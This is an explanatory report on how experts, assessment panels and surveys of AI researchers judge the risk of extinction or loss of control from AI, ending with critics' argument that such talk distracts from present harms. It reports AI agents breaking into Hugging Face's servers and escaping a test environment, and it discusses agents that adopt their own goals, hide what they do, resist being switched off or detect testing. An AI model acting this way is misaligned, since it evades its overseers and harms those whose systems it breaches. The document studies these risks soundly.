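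*Pacing the Frontier* published comments from 76 signatories, which show that people signed the same request for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help to establish common knowledge, and he hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought an American-backed effort was vital to the liberty of the free world.

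Much smaller letters have achieved more. Belfield describes how 50 researchers announced in April 2018 that they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company. The university soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. In the same month about 3,000 Google employees opposed Project Maven, a military contract, and by June Google had announced that it wouldn't renew the contract.

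Belfield attributes such victories to bargaining power. AI specialists are scarce, so an employer that ignores them risks losing people it can't easily replace. The researchers who boycotted KAIST and the employees who opposed Maven also each appealed to an institution that could grant their request by itself. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have at least as much bargaining power, but they appealed to a government, and many of the managers they might have pressured signed too.

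### Assessment panels

Governments can learn what scientists think about climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its scientists assess published research rather than doing their own, and they use defined terms to say how probable their conclusions are, so "likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow and lets governments soften the text, but it also makes it hard for them to claim later that the findings surprised them.

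Several groups have tried to do something similar for AI. The most detailed result is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. An interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that February, with guidance from more than 100 experts.

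More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the text. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also sent comments, as did civil society groups. The writers could accept or reject this advice. Bengio has final responsibility for the text, and governments don't have to approve it. This gave the writers far more freedom than the IPCC's, but a government that dislikes the findings can say it never agreed to them.

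The report also recommends no policies. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They expected the United Nations' new panel to help cover the broader concerns.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries. Minkara lists their backgrounds as academia, business, civil society, government and international organisations. They serve in a personal capacity, and their terms run until February 2029. The panel's preliminary report (2026), released in July, covers subjects from farming and children's rights to loss of control. The UN resolution that created the panel forbids it to consider military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons.

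Singapore's government supports a third effort, with a narrower aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries thought researchers should study. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The 2026 edition updates one from 2025 and follows a two-day meeting in May. It states that it is "not a policy document". It also argues that competitors give up little or nothing by agreeing on research priorities, which probably explains why Chinese and American rivals could agree on them.

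The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together a much smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists, who have used much stronger language. In Beijing in March 2024, they warned that AI might pose existential risks within their lifetimes and proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They had little trouble agreeing on this language because most of them were already worried.

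### How the panels describe loss of control

Bengio and colleagues recorded the disagreement about loss of control most fully. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly", and they give no probability. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

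This follows Bengio's promise in the interim edition, which the UK government published, to treat disagreement among experts with "intellectual honesty". A minister who reads the current edition will learn which questions divide people who expect a catastrophe from those who don't, but not whether to expect one.

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, said its members required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member had to endorse every point.

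The rule kept out extreme claims. In their executive summary, the panel's members warn of "catastrophic outcomes" but do not mention extinction. The rule may also have kept out doubts. The members write that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give agents more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. They list jobs, biological weapons and the environment among the subjects on which they can't yet draw confident conclusions, but not loss of control. A reader could conclude that experts are more united on loss of control than Bengio and colleagues found in February.

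The Singapore Consensus records agreement that AI systems' ability to undermine human control has become a major practical challenge for safety testing and is an early warning of possible loss of control. It avoids the question of how likely that loss is. It lists research problems that people can agree on whatever they think about extinction, such as how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested.

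The most recent assessment is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), which concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer. In it, Bengio explained that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's members first gave a mundane explanation, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

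In that brief, loss of control means that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition is much broader than the one Bengio and colleagues had set in February. The Hugging Face incident arguably met the brief's definition while it lasted, but it did not meet the February one, because people stopped the agents without enormous cost. Two experts could therefore both call loss of control likely even if one means a serious security breach and the other means the end of human government. Until the panels use the same definition, nobody can safely compare their findings or tell whether expert opinion is changing.

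The September brief also shows the weakness of annual reports. Bengio and colleagues had used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control. The incident made their report look dated when it was only months old, though it didn't refute that conclusion. The UN panel can respond faster with short briefs. Its next full report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

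### When governments listen to experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals whose expertise gives them authority on a policy question. Its members share basic values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Belfield gives the example of the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.

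Belfield also uses five conditions, drawn from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which such groups tend to persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- They have respected numerical data, and their goals fit those of existing institutions.
- They get involved early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.
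- They are more credible and more united than their opponents.

In early 2020, Belfield thought that AI researchers broadly met these conditions. They had put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, and 52 experts were advising the European Commission on rules for AI. But he expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political.

Researchers who warn of existential risk now have prominence and ample access, but much less of the right kind of data. Belfield noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons could not measure the humanitarian harm until someone had deployed the weapons. The problem is worse for loss of control, because the most convincing data would come from the disaster itself. Laboratory tests and incidents such as the one at Hugging Face help, but experts disagree about how far to extrapolate from them.

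The experts' weakest point is their lack of unity. Belfield counted research on fairness and research on safety as the work of one community, but the reply to the pause letter showed that many of these people wanted different policies. Even among those who fear extinction, some want a ban, others want tools for a possible slowdown, and others only want more research. They share a belief about a danger but are not yet an epistemic community by Haas's definition. This suggests that governments will easily adopt the experts' vocabulary but struggle to identify what the experts want done.

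A government can also reject the whole process. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, Newsday reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The *International AI Safety Report* lists experts nominated by China but none nominated by the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The IPCC's line-by-line approval would be of limited use for AI if the most important government refused to take part.

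### Can organisers choose their own consensus?

Sceptics of all these efforts can object that the choice of participants determines the conclusion. Suppose a field is evenly split over whether extinction is plausible, and an organiser invites 95 people who think it is and five who don't. Any statement that the 95 support will pass a rule requiring 90% agreement, even though half the field might reject it. This can happen without anyone lying or applying pressure, because the organiser may have invited the people who seemed most interested in the subject.

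The same people also turn up repeatedly. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang sit on that committee and are senior advisers to the report. Casper and Mindermann, two of the Singapore lead writers, also worked on the report. A minister who receives three documents with similar warnings might mistake them for three independent judgments.

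But the choice of members can also make a panel too reassuring. The 2009 AAAI panel consisted of distinguished AI researchers, and it found the warnings from people outside the field unconvincing. Anyone who dismisses today's panels because of how organisers chose their members should be just as suspicious of the 2009 panel.

Some recent panels also include well-known doubters. Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Sayash Kapoor belongs to its writing group. The two have argued at length that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually. They don't necessarily endorse every page, and readers can't tell from the published text which arguments they won. But they could object to weak claims before publication, and Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe for years, put his name to a text that includes their side of the argument.

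The Secretary-General recommended the UN panel's members and the General Assembly appointed them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, so Bengio did not choose them either. The members include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Not all of them share the alarm of people like Jacob Coxon. On the day the panel released its brief on Hugging Face, Joëlle Barral, a member who works for Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio said the trouble with shouting very loudly is that someone else can shout just as loudly, and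 he called for a rational global discussion.

When panel members who dislike apocalyptic talk still agree that current safeguards are inadequate, their agreement is better evidence for that claim than a unanimous vote among people already convinced of it. But it does not show how many AI researchers hold each view, because nobody chose the members at random. Sceptics may make up a tenth of the panel but half of the field.

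## What surveys of AI researchers do and do not show

Letters and panels don't show how many researchers hold each view, and each side says the other doesn't speak for the field. Anonymous surveys come closest to a count. Katja Grace, who has led four large surveys of AI researchers, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that people have often assumed nobody working in AI is worried about existential risk. A team at University College London (UCL), which includes Jack Stilgoe, had the opposite concern, that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and highlight extreme promises and threats.

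The best-known figure from Grace's surveys is 5%, and the best-known from UCL's is 3%. These are answers to different questions, though people can easily mistake them for rival answers to the same one.

### Where the 5% comes from

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The group looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic vaguely so that it wouldn't mainly attract people who worried about risk. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

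Near the end of the survey, each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
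| The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median would be the middle answer, 5%, but the mean would be 16.2%. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

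The 5% figure is the median probability that respondents gave, and it is a more serious misreading to take it as the share of AI researchers who are worried. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave 10% or more. It is also wrong to report that experts have calculated a 5% risk. They were guessing, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating their guesses as a reliable guide to the truth.

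Professional forecasters can also confuse the share of people who hold a view with the probability that the view is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But every panelist could be sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen and still expect 23% of their colleagues to say it had. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

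### How much the wording mattered

The second question in Grace's survey was about extinction caused by losing control of AI. Its median answer was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any cause, even though one cause can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual respondent was inconsistent, because nobody saw more than one of the questions, but the wording probably changed how people thought about the problem. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

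Wording had even larger effects on forecasts of AI progress. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the same point was 34 years away. The expected date was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about all tasks, but 2116 when they asked about all occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks.

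The most extreme example comes from a related study of college graduates described by Grace and colleagues. Some graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to state the existential risk from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way.

If researchers reacted as strongly as that, the 5% would mean very little. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%. This is reasonable, and many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are even harder to explain as clumsy attempts to express a tiny risk. The survey is still far too imprecise to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk, but it gives much better evidence that most respondents did not consider the risk negligible.

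### Who answered, and who didn't

About 85% of the researchers who received the invitation didn't respond. If worried people had been much more likely to reply, the survey would greatly exaggerate the field's concern. Grace's best evidence against this comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and people who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

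Sceptics might still have declined to take part. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to give their reasons, and only 12 did. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Suppose that a tenth of the people who ignored the 2023 survey were sceptics of this kind who would have answered 0%, and that the rest would have answered like the respondents. The sceptics would be 8.5% of everyone invited, and the median for the whole group would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers received, which AI Impacts reports was still 5%. The median for the whole group could be close to zero only if such sceptics made up a much larger share of the people who ignored the survey.

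In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was higher, at 10%.

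Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace's survey had left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish only there were not surveyed, so the results represent authors at the large technical conferences better than they represent everyone who studies AI.

### Where the 3% comes from

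*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a UCL survey of a broader group. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, including social scientists and people who use AI in other fields, and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

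O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited, compared with Grace's 15%.

Another survey asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" because its team thought Grace's approach treated researchers as oracles and asked for probabilities that hid their uncertainty. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, below hype at 5.1%.

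The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though some of those answers might belong under existential risk as this report defines it. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories. Existential risk would therefore still be the main worry of a minority. A fair comparison would also combine the different kinds of misuse, which O'Donovan and colleagues put at nearly 25% of answers.

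Survey respondents' main worries also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half thought it was, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that when researchers chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were the same as the British public's: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The team had expected the two groups to disagree about risks. Researchers were, however, far more hopeful than the public about the benefits. The team concluded that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already clearly concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

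The survey let each respondent name only one main worry. The answers show that existential risk doesn't dominate researchers' thinking, which usefully corrects some headlines, but they don't show whether researchers think the subject is worth discussing. Only 4.5% named bias as their main worry, 4.0% named privacy and 1.3% named the environment. Those low figures don't mean that researchers want governments to stop discussing bias or pollution.

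### How 5% and 3% can both be right

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, and a 70% chance that AI-generated lies seriously damage elections within a few years. The Grace survey would record her answer as 5%, while the UCL survey would record her main worry as misinformation.

Suppose that 97 out of 100 researchers think as she does, while the other three put extinction at 40% and worry about it most. The median estimate is then 5%, and 3% of the group name existential risk as their biggest worry, so both survey results can be correct for the same 100 people.

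Other answers in Grace's survey suggest that many real researchers think along these lines. Asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. About 54% called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

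A critic could object that people who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction would worry about little else. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 5% chance that everyone dies means an expected 415 million deaths. Few people who ranked dangers by multiplying probability by harm would put misinformation above that.

There are several possible explanations. Most people don't rank their worries this way, and some may worry more about what they expect to see soon or can do something about. Grace's question also covered permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone, and AI Impacts admits that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. Some respondents may also have answered 5% without taking the possibility seriously. The surveys don't show which of these explanations are right, but the last one would weaken the claim that the field is worried.

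Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also worry about it. In Grace's survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

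### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, examined the reasons for these differences. He surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics, on their beliefs about AI and their knowledge of certain technical terms. He found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future AIs would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

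Despite this split, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 121%, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These respondents think the risks are exaggerated but still deserve researchers' concern, which is roughly the attitude that a normal debate needs.

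Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety research. Only 21% of the experts surveyed knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

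Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry may explain their knowledge instead. The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

His own experiment gives the theory little support. Participants read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then answered questions about their beliefs again. Concern rose slightly, but he could not show that the reading had caused the change, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The response rate was about 10%, so his sample may also contain too many people who were already interested in AI safety.

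Safety specialists give much higher estimates than the authors in Grace's survey. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the existential risk and AI safety communities agreed to publish their answers to a poll. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also said 25% when he estimated the chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*

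Supporters of the safety community can say that these people have studied the problem most closely, while sceptics can say that they chose this career because they already thought the risk was high. Grace's respondents show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little. Neither side can prove its explanation, because no survey randomly assigned people to spend years studying the risk. The poll of 59 leaders is good evidence of what the safety community believes, but very poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

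Different groups may be estimating the chances of different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% without more safeguards. They defined this as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a severe cyberattack could meet the definition without killing anyone.

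### Should anyone ask about extinction?

Some researchers think the questions in the AI Impacts survey were themselves harmful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, read them and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research that would do so.

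Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how that would happen. He believed people were using such vague ideas as a "smokescreen" to distract from more urgent problems.

Others questioned the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also says she spent much of the money on rewards to attract less interested people. The UCL team isn't neutral either, since Stilgoe had publicly criticised talk of distant AI risk. Both teams' questions deserve closer scrutiny than their funding.

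Grace's main defence is that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. If nobody in the field were worried, the public would have good reason to relax. She adds that governments already act on guesses about the future when they decide to speed up or restrain a technology. She would rather they used the guesses of thousands of informed people than those of whoever happens to be in the room.

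Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies only to a general question about the long-term effects of human-level AI, which asked respondents to assume that someone would build it. The three direct questions about extinction didn't require that assumption, and their medians were at least as high. But they came at the end, after respondents had spent some time imagining very powerful machines. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by asking half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

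Researchers' estimates of extinction risk did not rise noticeably during 2023, as they should have if public discussion had made extinction seem more credible to them. AI Impacts asked two of the same questions in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction, and again in October 2023, when the subject was on front pages around the world. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%, and the means hardly changed. On the general question, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median had also been 5% in 2016, when the subject was much less respectable. The rounds covered somewhat different groups of researchers, but they suggest that publicity changed what people said openly far more than what they told an anonymous survey.

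Dietterich's criticism of how others use the results is stronger. When the paper came out in January 2024, journalists reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Readers would not have learned from those headlines that the figure included disempowerment, or that it doubled when the question was worded differently. Grace and colleagues had explained both points in the paper. Better reporting could fix much of this without anyone having to stop surveying researchers.

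UCL's open question avoids suggesting answers, but it doesn't show what respondents think of risks they didn't mention. Asking about a risk directly does show this, though it can suggest a concern they didn't already have. Researchers who want to know how likely people think extinction is and how much it matters to them need to ask both kinds of question, preferably in the same survey.

Surveys can also ask about things that people can check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that a 5% chance of extinction at an unspecified date is not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted measurable harms. For example, they expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progressed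 rapidly than if it progressed slowly.

When expert forecasts about AI can be checked, they sometimes prove wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Experts who underestimate AI's progress may also underestimate its dangers, though faster progress could also produce better safeguards.

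### Most of the evidence is old

The largest surveys took place long before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. UCL published its paper in March 2026 but collected the answers in 2024. AI Impacts held another round in 2024 and wrote in autumn 2025 that its results were "coming soon".

Some experts have become more worried since then. Two days after Coxon's resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But the views of a few prominent people can't show whether opinion across the field has changed.

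The surveys conducted since the summer are small. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Most still thought the main dangers came from how people use AI, much as UCL's respondents had two years earlier, and nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

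Almost 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, which may be the Cybernews one, wanted to slow or stop it. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents favoured slower progress, but she had asked which speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Small changes in wording have had large effects on survey answers, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend.

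The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

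| Survey | Date | Respondents | Finding on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | 78% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Poll of safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Median of 25% before 2100 |
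| Cybernews, via Playtech | October 2026 | 103 | 64% found a major risk within five years at least somewhat plausible |
| Svenska Dagbladet, via Omni | November 2026 | 50 | Estimates ranged from low to 60–80%, and some declined to give one |

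## The argument that talk of distant risk draws attention from present harms

The UCL team advised researchers to work on harms that already worry people instead of speculating about future ones. That advice assumes, at least in part, that the two compete. Many critics of the extinction debate also think they compete. Their distraction argument is that talk of distant AI risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms.

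Even someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can accept this argument if they think public debate does nothing to lower that risk and makes it harder for people already harmed by AI to be heard.

### What the critics say

The editors of the journal *Nature* gave the argument its best-known form in June 2023, a month after hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In their headline, they told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

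*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

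Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already objected in May, when Geoffrey Hinton's warnings were in the news. They pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for many years. One of their examples was the water used to cool data centres, which they put at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre. They wrote that focusing on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI already affects. Their frustration is easy to understand, since researchers had documented real harm for years and a much more speculative warning was now leading the news.

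Timnit Gebru has made this argument for years. In June 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, she called the extinction story a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she said that company heads market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable ones, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She also accused them of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. Courts already know how to deal with faulty products, but officials who come to see AI as a mysterious new power may think they need new laws before they can act.

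Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects that the debate treats some people's lives as more important than others'. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argued that waiting for a threat that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that she told a conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

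The most forceful example comes from war. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, published a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, recounts the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 report that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender in Gaza to draw up kill lists. Other automated systems, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the targets to their homes, where the army bombed them, usually at night with their families present. The army has denied using AI to identify militants.

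If Abraham is right, the software did what its users wanted, and the kind of failure that most worries safety researchers did not occur. Even a perfect method for keeping AI under its operators' control would not have saved any of these families. The Nation also quotes the writer Richard Seymour, who argues that the purposes built into any technology are human, and that people lose sight of this when they talk about machines as if they had wills of their own.

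Yet the same essay concedes that nobody can completely dismiss the researchers' fears. It calls AI clearly the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, and proposes nationalising the companies and creating an international non-proliferation system. Its author objects to what dominates the debate but doesn't want the debate to end.

### Three possible losses and a charge about motives

These critics mean different things by distraction. Some mean that the public hears less about present harms, or hears about them from the wrong people. Prospect complains that journalists believe industry insiders too readily while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". Distraction can also mean that people hear about a harm but stop resisting it, which a count of newspaper articles would not show. El Louadi uses the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term "epistemic extortion" for the idea that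 people accept present harms in exchange for averting a future apocalypse.

Other critics say that talk of distant risk diverts money from work on present harms. El Louadi argues that funding goes to rules that nobody can design, because the machine they would govern doesn't exist. His reason has weakened since November 2025, when he listed the misalignment of superintelligence among risks that nobody had observed. Nobody has observed a superintelligence yet, but people who design rules can now study a real incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

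Lawmakers' time is a third possible loss. Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, interviewed the technology journalist Paris Marx, who blamed "a mix of science fiction and delusion" for distracting people from real harms. A legislature sits for a limited number of days, so a committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on facial recognition or automated decisions about welfare benefits.

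Gebru's charge that talk of extinction is a diversion tactic is different, because it concerns motives. Companies might raise the subject deliberately so that officials leave their current business alone. But they could try this and fail, and even sincere warnings could draw attention from present harms. Evidence about what executives want therefore can't settle whether the public, funders or legislators pay less attention to those harms as a result.

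### When present harms lose attention

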